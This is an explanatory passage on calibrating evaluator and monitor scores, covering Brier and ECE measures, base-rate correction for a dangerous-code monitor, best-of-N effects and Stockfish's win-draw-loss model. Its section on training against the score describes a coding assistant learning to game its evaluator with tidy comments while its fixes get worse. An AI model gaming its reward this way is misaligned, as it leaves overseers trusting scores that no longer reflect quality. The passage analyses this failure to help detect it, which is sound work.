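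Dimitriadis and his co-authors draw one of two kinds of band instead of error bars. For a consistency band, they repeatedly simulate outcomes as if every stated probability were right, redraw the curve each time, and shade the range around the diagonal that covers, say, 90% of the results. A curve well outside the band is evidence of miscalibration. A confidence band surrounds the fitted curve and shows where the true rates may lie. Both bands assume independent cases, so they will be too narrow if the test set contains ten fixes for each bug.

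### The three parts of the Brier score

For n cases with stated probabilities pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, the Brier score is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)². If the evaluator uses only a few distinct probabilities, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

Here wₖ is the share of cases with stated probability pₖ, oₖ is their observed success rate, and ō is the base rate, the success rate over all cases. The first part, reliability, measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better despite its name. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the base rate, and higher resolution lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the base rate.

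At a base rate of 30%, the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An evaluator that always outputs 30% has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its Brier score is 0.21. Another evaluator outputs 50% for half of the cases and 10% for the other half, and both figures match the observed frequencies. Its resolution is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04, which lowers its Brier score to 0.17. Both evaluators are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps people choose between cases.

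If the second evaluator's probabilities for the same two halves were too extreme, at 70% and 5%, its expected calibration error would rise to 0.125. Its Brier score would be about 0.19, still better than the 0.21 of the perfectly calibrated constant prediction.

Dimitriadis and colleagues calculated the three parts for four methods of forecasting rain in Niamey, using isotonic regression to estimate the true rates.

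| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Historical rain frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Logistic model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

A forecaster who stated the overall rain frequency every day would have scored 0.244, and the raw ensemble did worse. But it separated wet days from dry ones better than two of the other methods. A better map could have brought its score down to as low as 0.200, though that figure is optimistic because it comes from fitting and testing on the same 86 days.

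The formula needs care when nearly every case has its own stated probability. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that if all the probabilities are distinct, each case becomes a group of one and the reliability part equals the whole Brier score. Binning avoids this, but the formula then breaks down the score of the binned probabilities rather than the original ones. The isotonic version avoids both problems.

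### Why ECE depends on the bins

Expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ w_b |ō_b − p̄_b|,

where w_b is the share of cases in bin b, ō_b is their success rate and p̄_b is their average stated probability. Suppose 75% of fixes pass, and an evaluator states 74% for all the fixes that pass and 76% for all those that fail. If one bin runs from 70% to 80%, its average stated probability is 74.5%, and the ECE is 0.005. If a bin edge lies at 75%, the ECE is 0.385. An engineer who merges everything above 75% would merge only the broken fixes, although the first ECE looks excellent. This is a version of an example that Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, use to show how a tiny change in the forecasts can make ECE jump.

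Small samples push ECE up. With 100 cases spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated evaluator an ECE of about 0.10. With 10,000 cases it is about 0.01. An ECE of 0.08 is therefore a concern with 10,000 cases but not with 100. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this bias is worst for the best-calibrated models, which makes two good evaluators hard to compare. The engineer can estimate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated map would get on the same number of cases by simulating outcomes from the stated probabilities, as for a consistency band.

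Rare events also make the expected calibration error (ECE) look too good. Lane notes that a model that predicts 0.1% when the true rate is 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but its ECE is only 0.009.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a theorem that every estimator of the true, unbinned calibration error can be badly wrong for some distribution of cases, however large the sample. This is because success rates could differ sharply between predictions of 74.1% and 74.2%, and we can't rule this out from a finite sample without assuming that success rates vary smoothly with the prediction.

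Lane reports that bins with equal numbers of cases have less bias than bins of equal width. Chatterjee and Barber do away with bins. They sort the cases by stated probability and calculate

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁),

where case i + 1 is the next one in the sorted list. Neighbours have almost the same stated probability. If it is right, their errors are unrelated and the products average out to about zero. If it is 10 points too high for both, the products average 0.01. The measure estimates the mean squared gap, and for the evaluator that stated 74% and 76% it gives about 0.195, with no bin edge to choose. It can still miss success rates that swing up and down very quickly along the scale.

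Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error, a measure for people who act on thresholds. For every interval of stated probabilities, they add up yᵢ − pᵢ (outcome minus stated probability) for the cases inside it and divide by the total number of cases. The cutoff error is the largest absolute value among the results. If the losses from a false positive and a false negative add up to 1 and the cutoff error is 0.02, no adjustment that keeps the probabilities in the same order could reduce the average loss by more than 0.04, whatever the threshold. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) offers a measure that also covers adjustments that change the order. For most engineers, a reliability diagram and the parts of the Brier score are enough. Anyone who reports ECE should also give the number of bins and cases.

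### Groups whose errors cancel

All of these checks can miss large errors that cancel out between two groups. In the earlier example of 400 fixes, 62% was right on average but too low for the database half and too high for the interface half, so the reliability diagram shows a single point on the diagonal. Lane describes a grouping diagram that plots two success rates per bin, one for each of two groups chosen to make the difference as large as possible. The search for such groups will also find chance differences, so the engineer should confirm any difference it finds on new cases.

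Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires the probabilities from the score-to-probability map to match the success rate, within some tolerance, in every group on a list and at every level of probability. The groups may overlap, so one fix can belong to "database code", "long fixes" and "written by the cheaper assistant". Anything recorded before the outcome can define a group, including how confident the overseer was.

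The usual procedure is to find a group and a probability level where the gap exceeds the tolerance, shift those cases' probabilities by the size of the gap, and repeat. If the cases are a share w of the total and the gap is d, the correction lowers the Brier score by wd². Raising the database half from 62% to 90% lowers it by 0.5 × 0.28² = 0.0392, and lowering the interface half to 34% reduces it by the same amount. The procedure has to stop eventually because the Brier score can't drop below zero.

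Calibration holds only for the groups on the list, though. Suppose the map states 60% for every fix, and the true rates are:

| | Short fixes | Long fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Database code | 90% | 30% |
| Interface code | 30% | 90% |

With equal numbers in each cell, the pass rate is 60% for database code, interface code, short fixes and long fixes. All four groups look fine, yet every fix's probability is off by 30 points. Adding the four combinations to the list would solve this, but each new group needs its own cases. A long list also produces false alarms. If an engineer tests 40 combinations of group and probability level at the 5% significance level, about two will fail by chance.

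### When the base rate changes

Test sets often contain equal numbers of successes and failures, while the real event may be rare. Bayes' rule shows how to adjust the probabilities. For a score s,

P(event | s) / P(no event | s) = [P(s | event) / P(s | no event)] × [π/(1 − π)],

where π is the base rate. If the base rate changes to π′ and the first bracket stays the same, only the last factor changes. The new odds are therefore the old odds multiplied by

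[π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Suppose a monitor flags dangerous code changes, and its map, fitted on a balanced test set, converts a certain score to 90%. That probability is odds of 9 to 1, and the base-rate odds in the balanced set are 1. In use, 1% of changes are dangerous, so the new base-rate odds are 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101. Multiplying 9 by 0.0101 gives odds of 0.091, which is a probability of 8.3%.

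Counting cases gives the same answer. If 45% of dangerous changes and 5% of harmless ones get this score, a balanced set contains nine dangerous changes for every harmless one at that score. Among 10,000 real changes, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are harmless. Of these, 45 dangerous changes and 495 harmless ones get the score, so only 45 of the 540 changes with this score are dangerous.

The rule assumes that the mix of dangerous and harmless changes may differ, but that the scores within each group have the same distribution as before. This is plausible if somebody built the balanced set by discarding harmless changes at random, but not if the dangerous changes in the test set were crude and the real ones are well hidden. The engineer also needs a good estimate of the new base rate. If a random sample of 1,000 changes contains ten dangerous ones, the true rate could easily be between 0.4%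 and 1.6%, and the 90% could become anything from about 3.5% to 13%.

Harder problems usually change how scores relate to success, as well as the base rate, because a wrong solution to a hard problem may look as fluent as a right solution to an easy one. Park and colleagues compared a step verifier's scores with actual success rates on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and on problems from AIME, a harder American competition. For one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the verifier's ECE rose from 0.11 on MATH500 to 0.51 on AIME, while the model's accuracy fell from 76% to 14%. Maps from the score alone often failed, but retraining the verifier's last layer reduced the ECE on AIME to 0.07.

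The improvement is less impressive for weak models. A model with 1 billion parameters solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems, and the retrained verifier's ECE for it was 0.004. An evaluator that always gave a probability of zero would have had about the same ECE.

### Picking the best of several answers

Choosing among answers by their scores can make a map from scores to probabilities inaccurate, even when the prompts, the answering model and the evaluator stay the same. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and half are hard. A language model answers easy prompts correctly 90% of the time, and an evaluator flags 90% of its answers to them High. For hard prompts, the figures are 10% and 30%. Given the prompt, the flag is independent of whether the answer is right, so it only reflects how easy the prompt is.

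With one answer per prompt, 1,000 prompts produce 600 answers scored High. Of these, 450 are answers to easy prompts, and 405 of them are right. The other 150 are answers to hard prompts, and 15 of them are right. In total, 420 of the 600 High answers (70%) are right, so the engineer enters 70% for High in her map.

Now the developers sample four answers per prompt and show the overseer one flagged High, if any. At least one of the four is High for 1 − 0.1⁴ = 99.99% of easy prompts and 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of hard ones. The overseer sees about 500 High answers to easy prompts, 450 of them right, and 380 to hard prompts, 38 of them right. In total, 488 of the 880 High answers are right, or about 55%. Each hard prompt has four chances to get a High flag, so the share of hard prompts among the High answers rises from 25% to 43%.

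Picking the top score does no such harm when the candidates are independent cases. If the four answers belong to four different prompts drawn at random, a High answer picked from among them is right 70% of the time. The other three flags carry no information about its prompt, so

P(right | all four scores) = P(right | its own score).

When four answers come from the same prompt, the flags on the other three are evidence of how hard that prompt is. In the example, a High answer is right 89% of the time if all four answers were flagged High, but only 11% of the time if it was the only one. The engineer can therefore add the number of High flags as an input to the map, or refit the map on answers selected in the same way, and from the same number of samples, as those the overseer will see.

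With finer scores, picking the best of N answers also concentrates the choices at the very top of the scale, where the map usually rests on the fewest cases. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the expected success rate of the chosen answer as

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du,

where u is an answer's rank among answers to the same prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the success rate at that rank. For N = 64, nearly half of the chosen answers come from the top 1%. If the map overstates the success rate by 35 points in the top 1% and is right everywhere else, that adds only 0.0035 to the ECE over all answers. Among the chosen answers, the average overstatement is about 17 points.

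Gui and colleagues looked for this problem in public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all of which involved writing Python code, the top-scoring eighth of answers were right less often than the average answer to the same prompts. With the reward model InternLM2-7B, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 17 percentage points less often than picking at random. Capping the number of answers to choose from, with the cap chosen on half of the prompts and tested on the other half, recovered about 9 points on average in the six combinations.

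The data set dates from 2024, so newer reward models may do better, and failures at the top were rare even then. An ordinary measure of ranking accuracy predicted the failures almost as well as the new check. Still, the result limits the claim that picking the best of N needs only a good ranking, because a ranking that is good on average can be wrong at the top.

Selection can also favour exaggeration when answers come with a stated confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers a system that accepts only answers whose stated confidence reaches a minimum. If the minimum is 80% and the true chance of success is 50%, every accepted answer is overconfident. If the verifier also scores accepted answers higher when they state more confidence, taking the best of more samples picks an even more exaggerated one. The paper proves that calibration can get worse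 in this way even if the verifier makes no random errors.

### Training against the score

Picking the best of N only chooses among answers the policy already produces, whereas training changes which answers it produces. If developers reward the coding assistant for high scores, it learns whatever raises the score, including habits unrelated to whether the code works.

Suppose 60% of the fixes scored around 3.2 have sound logic and pass 90% of the time. The other 40% are weak fixes with tidy comments and pass 20% of the time, so the overall pass rate is 62%. Tidy comments are an easier way to reach 3.2 than sound logic, and training the assistant changes the mix to 30% sound and 70% weak. The evaluator still gives 3.2 and the map still turns it into 62%, but the true pass rate has dropped to 41%. The base-rate rule can't repair this, because failed fixes now get higher scores than they used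 to.

Training is likely to do more damage than selection because it can continue for many rounds, each building on the habits that earlier rounds rewarded, and because it can produce kinds of answer that were absent from the calibration file. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), cited by Gui and colleagues, found that optimising against a reward model can keep raising its score while true quality falls. An overseer who watches only the average score, or the average probability from an old map, would see steady improvement.

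*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests adding calibration to the training reward by subtracting a penalty |p − y|, where p is the probability that the language model gives to its chosen option and y is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if not. Absolute error rewards exaggerated probabilities, so this penalty would encourage the overconfidence it is meant to prevent. Squared error would avoid that problem, but both penalties require known correct answers, which the paper acknowledges are often missing for open-ended tasks.

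### A routine for keeping the map current

The engineer can't detect most of these changes from the scores alone, so she needs to collect new outcomes regularly. Each month she might draw 200 fixes at random, one per bug, and run the full test suite on all of them. She should draw the sample before anyone decides which fixes to merge, since merged fixes are a selected group. If overseers see only the best of several fixes, she should sample from fixes chosen the same way.

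She then adds up the stated probabilities to get the expected number of passes. If all 200 fixes have a stated probability of 62%, she expects 124. The standard deviation is the square root of Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), here about 6.9. She could set an alarm at three standard deviations, so that it goes off at 103 passes or fewer, or 145 or more. This would happen by chance in about 3% of years. If the true pass rate fell to 52%, the alarm would go off in roughly half of all months. Since gains in one group can hide losses in another, she should keep separate counts for the most important groups and for stated probabilities above the merging threshold.

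Frequent checks at the usual 5% level produce too many false alarms. Twelve monthly tests on separate samples have a 46% chance of producing at least one. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) warns that daily checks at that level will almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year. Repeated tests on a growing dataset reuse earlier data, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In simulations for *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), ten tests at the 5% level led to a false alarm 21% of the time, and ten at the 0.5% level reduced this to 3%. The same paper recommends restarting the counts each month or quarter, because a test on all data since deployment mixes recent drift with old, good results.

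If outcomes arrive one at a time, the engineer can use a running product that stays valid however often she checks it. Suppose the map states 80% and she worries that the true rate has dropped to 60%. She starts at 1, then multiplies by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 after each success and by 0.4/0.2 = 2 after each failure. If 80% is right, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, so the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the true rate is 60%, it reaches 20 after about 30 cases on average.

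This protection reduces sensitivity somewhat. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) tried a monitor of this type on runs of 500 consecutive estimates from a robot. Under large drift, it raised an alarm in only 9 of 20 runs, typically after about 143 estimates. A CUSUM chart, which *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) adapts to calibration, adds up the logarithms of such multipliers and resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative. The resets prevent a long period of good calibration from delaying the alarm, but false alarms will eventually happen. The user still has to specify what kind of miscalibration to look for.

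Some monitors don't need outcomes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes one that estimates calibration from summaries of new patients' data, such as their average risk scores. Such a monitor can give an early warning when the cases change. It would miss the tidy comments, because the scores could stay the same while the pass rate fell.

The engineer should collect new outcomes and refit as soon as she knows that something has changed, without waiting for an alarm. The change might be a new version of the evaluator or the assistant, further training, a different number of samples per prompt or a new definition of success. Stockfish's developers refit for new versions of their engine. A statistically significant gap is not always a reason to refit, because with enough data even a gap of half a percentage point becomes significant. The gap matters only if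 it moves cases across a threshold that somebody uses.

After an alarm, she first checks whether the scores still separate passes from failures. If the AUC hasn't dropped, refitting the map on recent cases will probably be enough. If only the base rate has moved, she can keep the slope and change b. The medical review describes a system that automates part of this by looking for the most recent stretch of stable data to refit on. If the AUC has dropped, the evaluator needs retraining. Until a new map passes a test on held-out bugs, she can withdraw the individual probabilities and give overseers the latest month's overall pass rate with its standard error.

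## A complete case: the chess engine Stockfish

Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers develop in public. Its developers publish the formula that turns its scores into probabilities, the number and type of games they fitted it to, and a note on every refit. Readers can therefore follow this calibration map from the problem that prompted it to its latest revision.

Chess programs traditionally report their evaluations in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An evaluation of +1.00 used to mean that White's advantage was worth about one extra pawn. These scores were never a good guide to the result. *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, a page by the developers of the rival engine Leela Chess Zero, points out that a player one pawn behind can often avoid losing and a player two pawns behind usually can't, but going from 10 pawns behind to 11 makes no difference.

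When programmers wrote Stockfish's evaluation by hand, they gave a pawn a fixed number of points and scored everything else on the same scale. In 2020, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a small neural network that would evaluate positions instead, and Stockfish 16.1 later removed the hand-written evaluation altogether. The network's scores aren't tied to material in the same way, but for two years the engine kept dividing them by 208, the old value of a pawn in the endgame.

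Joost VandeVondele, one of the developers, measured the result in November 2022. His note is available in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), on a site that tests each development version of Stockfish. It lists the score that the engine needed for a 50% chance of beating itself:

| Version | Internal score | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 237 | +1.13 |
| June 2021 | 240 | +1.15 |
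| April 2022 | 279 | +1.34 |
| July 2022 | 348 | +1.67 |

VandeVondele solved this by dividing the engine's internal score by the score that gives a 50% chance of winning, so that this score always appears as +1.00. Stockfish 15.1 introduced the new scale to the public, and its announcement said that evaluations would be a bit lower than before but consistent in future. That consistency depends on the developers updating the divisor whenever the engine changes.

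### The win-draw-loss model

Let v be the internal score for one side after the engine has searched ahead. The model gives that side's chances as

P(win) = 1/(1 + exp((a − v)/b)),

P(loss) = 1/(1 + exp((a + v)/b)),

P(draw) = 1 − P(win) − P(loss).

The second line is the first with −v in place of v, because one side loses when the other wins. The number a is the score at which a side wins half its games, and b determines how quickly the chance of winning changes around that score. Both curves have the S shape of logistic scaling.

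Both a and b depend on how much material is left. The *Stockfish WDL Calculator & Visualizer* explains that material is the total value of both sides' pieces, counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. A full board has 78 points. After the players exchange queens and a pair of pawns, 58 points are left, which the developers use as their reference point.

The latest refit, by Robert Nürnberg, dates from 1 September 2026. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), which reproduces his log, a is about 304 and b about 61 at 58 points. This gives the following chances:

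| Displayed score | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 50% |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.1% | 54% |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% | 75% |
| +1.50 | 92.5% | 7.5% | under 0.1% | 96% |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 99.7% |

The expected score is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw, since a draw is worth half a point. The chance of winning rises steeply in the middle of the curve, from 38% at +0.90 to 62% at +1.10, because every extra tenth of a pawn multiplies the odds of winning by 1.65.

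For other amounts of material, the refit uses two cubic polynomials. If x is the material count divided by 58,

a = −142.7x³ + 372.4x² − 340.7x + 415.2,

b = 5.9x³ + 15.6x² − 30.6x + 69.6.

An internal score of 304 therefore means a 57% chance of winning with a full board, 50% with 58 points of material left, and 35% with 17 points, when each side might have a rook and three or four pawns. The first version of the model, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020), already took the stage of the game into account because the developers had found that a side with a score of +1 was more likely to win in the early middlegame than in a late endgame. It measured the stage by move number, and for a while the developers defined +1.00 as a 50% chance of winning at move 32.

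The log also shows that the conversion between internal and displayed scores now uses the polynomial for a, so the divisor depends on the material on the board. A displayed score of +1.00 therefore means a 50% chance of winning at any stage the model covers. For other scores, the chance of winning still varies with material. By the same formulas, +0.50 means a 12% chance with a full board and a 6% chance with 17 points of material.

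Some displayed scores aren't on this curve. If the engine enters a position that an endgame database lists as won, it reports 200.00. According to Stockfish's documentation, 199.50 means the engine has found a forced way to reach such a position in 25 moves. The 0.50 difference is a count of 50 half-moves, not a probability. Someone who didn't know this might take 199.50 for a slightly worse position than 200.00, when both are certain wins.

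### The games behind the curve

For the September refit, Nürnberg used 2,046,412 games between versions of Stockfish from 19 to 29 August 2026, taken from Fishtest, the project's testing system. According to the Stockfish project's instructions for the fitting software, one program reads the game files and counts how often each combination of result, move number, material and score occurred. A second program uses the old constants to convert the displayed scores from the game files back to internal ones, then fits the model to the counts. If someone enters the wrong old constant, the new one will be wrong by the same factor.

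The developers also restrict which games they use. For an earlier refit, described in Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model*, they used only games played at 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, with each engine on a single processor thread. They kept only games between versions of nearly equal strength, which makes "an equally strong opponent" a fair description of the reference population. They also dropped positions with fewer than 17 points of material, because including them made the model less accurate for positions with more pieces. The probability displayed for a bare king-and-pawn ending is therefore based on positions with more material.

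When two top engines start from a balanced opening, nearly every game is a draw, so a model fitted to such games would have few examples of wins. Fishtest therefore uses a book of unbalanced openings, which give one side an advantage from the start. In the September data, only 50.3% of the positions came from drawn games. However, the model's estimate for +1.00 is then based mainly on games that began unbalanced. A side that gradually builds a +1.00 advantage over 30 moves from an equal start might have somewhat different chances.

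The games contain 109 million positions, about 53 per game. In the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies human chess players statistically, discusses one of his own graphs and says it is a "swiz" to treat positions from the same game as independent. Doing so does little harm here, because even if we count only games, the standard error of a 50% win rate is less than 0.04 percentage points. Overfitting isn't a concern either, because the model has only eight numbers to fit. If its probabilities are wrong, the likelier causes are that the curve has the wrong shape or that the games differ from the ones a user cares about.

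### Three years of refits

The divisor at the reference point has moved in both directions. In January 2024, it rose from 328 to 345 after the developers added a second network and internal evaluations "drifted upwards a bit" (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145*, 2024). A later refit raised it from 329 to 368, but the developers changed which games they used at the same time, so some of the increase may have come from the data. It reached 377 in March 2025 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054*, 2025) and 385 in January 2026 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119*, 2026), then dropped to 304 in September 2026.

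We can use the new curve to work out how misleading the old divisor had become. With a divisor of 385, the August engine displayed +1.00 when its internal score was 385. Its chance of winning was then

1/(1 + exp((304 − 385)/61)) = 0.79.

A user who had read the documentation would have taken this for a 50% chance. After the refit, +1.00 means 50% again, and the engine now displays +1.00 for positions where it used to display about +0.78.

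The likely cause is a new network. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records that the developers added one on 19 August 2026, trained with a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights). The games used for the refit start with a version from less than half an hour later. Nürnberg's note doesn't name a cause, but if it was the network, people who used development versions had misleading scores for up to 13 days. The refit took about a minute of computing time. An engineer who replaces the evaluator behind a coding assistant could face a shift of the same size, but probably wouldn't have two million finished cases to refit with ten days later.

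None of this affected how well Stockfish plays. The engine chooses moves by their internal scores and uses the win-draw-loss model only for display. Nürnberg writes that his patch changes the displayed values "and nothing else". The developers can therefore correct the probabilities without risking the engine's strength. Regan described a drawback in *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018), a blog post about his statistical model. Only the order of a program's scores affects its moves, so the goal of winning gives developers no reason to make the scores accurate. The commercial engine Houdini advertised "calibrated" evaluations, but Regan found that they didn't match his data from human games at any rating.

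The refits don't correct saved evaluations. A game annotated in August and again in September could have different numbers for the same position even if the engine's underlying evaluation hadn't changed. To compare them, the reader needs to know the engine version, which isn't always easy to match to a scale. The announcement of Stockfish 19, for example, describes a new network and new training methods but doesn't mention the divisor.

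The draw rate at 0.00 has also moved against expectations so far, falling slightly from 99.0% in the March 2025 fit to 98.7% in September 2026. Stockfish's documentation says that it will approach 100% as engines get stronger.

### The same score for human players

Most people who look at a Stockfish score are following a game between humans. In *Sliding-Scale Problems*, Regan plotted results against engine evaluations for strong amateurs, rated within 10 points of 2000 on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating. The data fitted a logistic curve almost perfectly. Players who were a pawn ahead scored about 70% on average, roughly what a player scores against an opponent rated 150 points lower. The curve was steeper for stronger players, so an extra pawn matters little to a beginner but is usually enough for a world champion to win.

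Human curves also differ at the extremes. For his 2000-rated players, the best curve levelled off at about 97.5% instead of 100%, because some of them failed to win even completely winning positions. Stockfish's model has no such limit and rates a win as nearly certain at +3.00.

Lichess, a free chess site, uses a formula for humans. According to Lichess's page on its accuracy metric, the percentage it displays for an advantage of c centipawns is equivalent to

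100/(1 + exp(−0.00368208c)).

At +1.00 this formula gives 59%. Lichess calls the result "Win%", but the two players' percentages always add up to 100, which leaves no separate share for draws. The result makes more sense as an expected score, so it should be compared with Stockfish's expected score of 75%, not its 50% chance of winning.

Lichess says it based the formula on games among players rated 2300. *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), by the formula's author, gives more detail. The author started with all 87 million games from June 2022, kept those in which both players were rated at least 2300 and had at least eight minutes each, and removed games that ended on time, by abandonment or in a quick draw or loss. This left 75,000 data points. Stronger players convert advantages more reliably, and players blunder more when short of time, so the author later fitted the model separately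 for different ratings and time controls. Lichess's published formula uses neither rating nor time control, so the same engine score gives the same percentage in a beginner's game as in a master's.

It is less clear which version of the pawn the formula assumes. Neither Lichess nor the author says which version of Stockfish evaluated the June 2022 games, but people played them five months before the change of scale. Lichess has since switched from Stockfish 15.1 to 16 and then to 16.1, according to *Releases*, the change log of its analysis software, and all three use the new scale. According to VandeVondele's figures, today's +1.00 would have been +1.15 in the version of June 2021 and +1.67 in that of July 2022, which the formula converts to 60% and 65%. The old scale can therefore explain at most about 6 of the 16 points between 59% and 75%. Most of the rest is probably due to the players.

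*Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, by the blogger jk_182, applies the same type of curve to stronger players. jk_182 started with about 4,500 games from top tournaments, large open tournaments and the chess olympiad, and fitted the curve only to those in which one player was rated above 2500 and the other was within 50 points of that player's rating. The resulting curve was about twice as steep as Lichess's.

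| Players | Expected score at +1.00 | Expected score at +3.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Lichess players rated 2300 or more | 59% | 75% |
| Grandmasters | 68% | 91% |
| Stockfish against itself, August 2026 | 75% | over 99.9% |

According to the blogger, the 91% figure for grandmasters is too high, because grandmasters scored less than the curve predicts in positions evaluated at +3.00 or higher. A curve that approached 100% more slowly fitted those positions better.

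The table leaves out Regan's 2000-rated players because their 70% isn't comparable. It would put them above the grandmasters, which contradicts his finding that stronger players get more out of an advantage. Regan wrote in 2018, when engines still had hand-written evaluations, and a one-pawn advantage on their scales was not the same as +1.00 today. Lichess ratings also differ from World Chess Federation ratings. We can only compare two groups of players properly if the same engine version evaluated their games, as in Regan's curves.

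Despite these problems, the percentages are easier to use than centipawns for judging mistakes. By Lichess's formula, a player who loses 300 centipawns in an equal position drops from 50% to 25%. The same loss at +10.00 lowers the percentage by less than 5 points. Lichess uses these drops to label moves as inaccuracies, mistakes or blunders. If it used a fixed centipawn limit instead, it would label harmless moves in winning positions as blunders.

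The evidence on how players understand the new scale is anecdotal. In *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations*, a discussion on the TalkChess forum, someone asked whether a 50% chance of winning meant that the position was equal. It doesn't, because the other 50% includes draws. In another discussion, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a Lichess user asked which winning chances were still valid, since the site and the Stockfish documentation gave different ones for the same score. Another user explained that one curve came from human games and the other from Stockfish playing itself. Both people who were confused had read the definition of the number, so some players who haven't read it are probably confused too, but two forum posts aren't enough to estimate how many.

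### Leela's three probabilities

Stockfish can display the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, but it calculates all three from the score and the material count. In its model, the odds of winning multiplied by the odds of losing always equal exp(−2a/b), which is about 0.00004 when the material count is 58. If the chance of winning is 40%, the chance of losing must then be less than 0.01%. The model therefore cannot represent a position that either side could easily win.

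Leela Chess Zero (LCZero or Lc0) has a neural network that directly estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Until July 2019 its networks gave only an expected score. In one example of the newer output, the chances are 39.5% for a win, 32.4% for a draw and 28.1% for a loss, which gives an expected score of 55.7%. A quiet position with an 11.4% chance of a win, an 88.6% chance of a draw and no chance of a loss has the same expected score, but a player who needs only a draw would much prefer it.

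LCZero illustrates the difference with two drawn games between Leela and Stockfish from the 17th Top Chess Engine Championship final. In game 53, Stockfish's score was 0.0 from move 22 onwards, while Leela's estimated chance of a draw stayed below 50% until move 50, with real winning chances for both sides. In game 71, Leela gave a draw a very high probability from early on. These games show what a single number can hide, but they aren't evidence of whether Leela's probabilities were accurate.

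Outputting probabilities directly doesn't make them right for every purpose either. Leela's network learns from games the program plays against itself, with some moves chosen at random to produce more varied positions. The random moves cause blunders, which the developers have to correct for in the training data. At the starting position, recent networks give a draw a probability of about 58%, although top engines draw nearly all their games from that position.

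Version 0.30 of the program lets users adjust the probabilities to the players. The announcement (Lc0, 2023) recommends entering White's rating and the difference between the two players' ratings. The ratings refer to fast games, so users should add 50 points for each doubling of thinking time. If a player rated 2200 has White against one rated 2000, and both have eight times as long to think as in a fast game, the user enters 2350 for White and a difference of 200. The program then adjusts the spread of the results and shifts them towards the stronger player.

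The same version adopted Stockfish's convention that +1.00 means White has a 50% chance of winning. According to the Lc0 project, this is still roughly the effect of removing a black edge pawn from the starting position. The project also says that the two engines' evaluations are now directly comparable, but this is only partly true. Both use +1.00 for a 50% chance of a win, but Stockfish's figure applies to games against itself at one time control, while Lc0's applies to whatever players the user has entered.

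The Lc0 announcement describes the adjusted probabilities as more realistic but doesn't compare them with the results of human games. It does mention one limitation, which is that the search is as strong as before and finds combinations the players would miss. If White has a win that depends on ten difficult moves, Lc0 will find it and rate White's chances accordingly, even in a game between beginners. Adjusting for the players' ratings can account for how often they make mistakes on average, but not for how hard this particular win is to find.

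## Reward models and step verifiers

Stockfish's developers could fit a win curve because every chess game has a result. Most reward models learn from people's preferences between pairs of answers. These data contain no outcomes for individual answers, so a score can't be converted into a probability without a second answer to compare it with or a separate record of outcomes. Step verifiers are easier to calibrate because a language model can finish a half-written solution and a program can check the final answer.

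### Why one score has no probability

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the usual training method from the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives every answer a positive strength s, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = s_A/(s_A + s_B).

The reward model's score is the logarithm of the strength, so s = eʳ. Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

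P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

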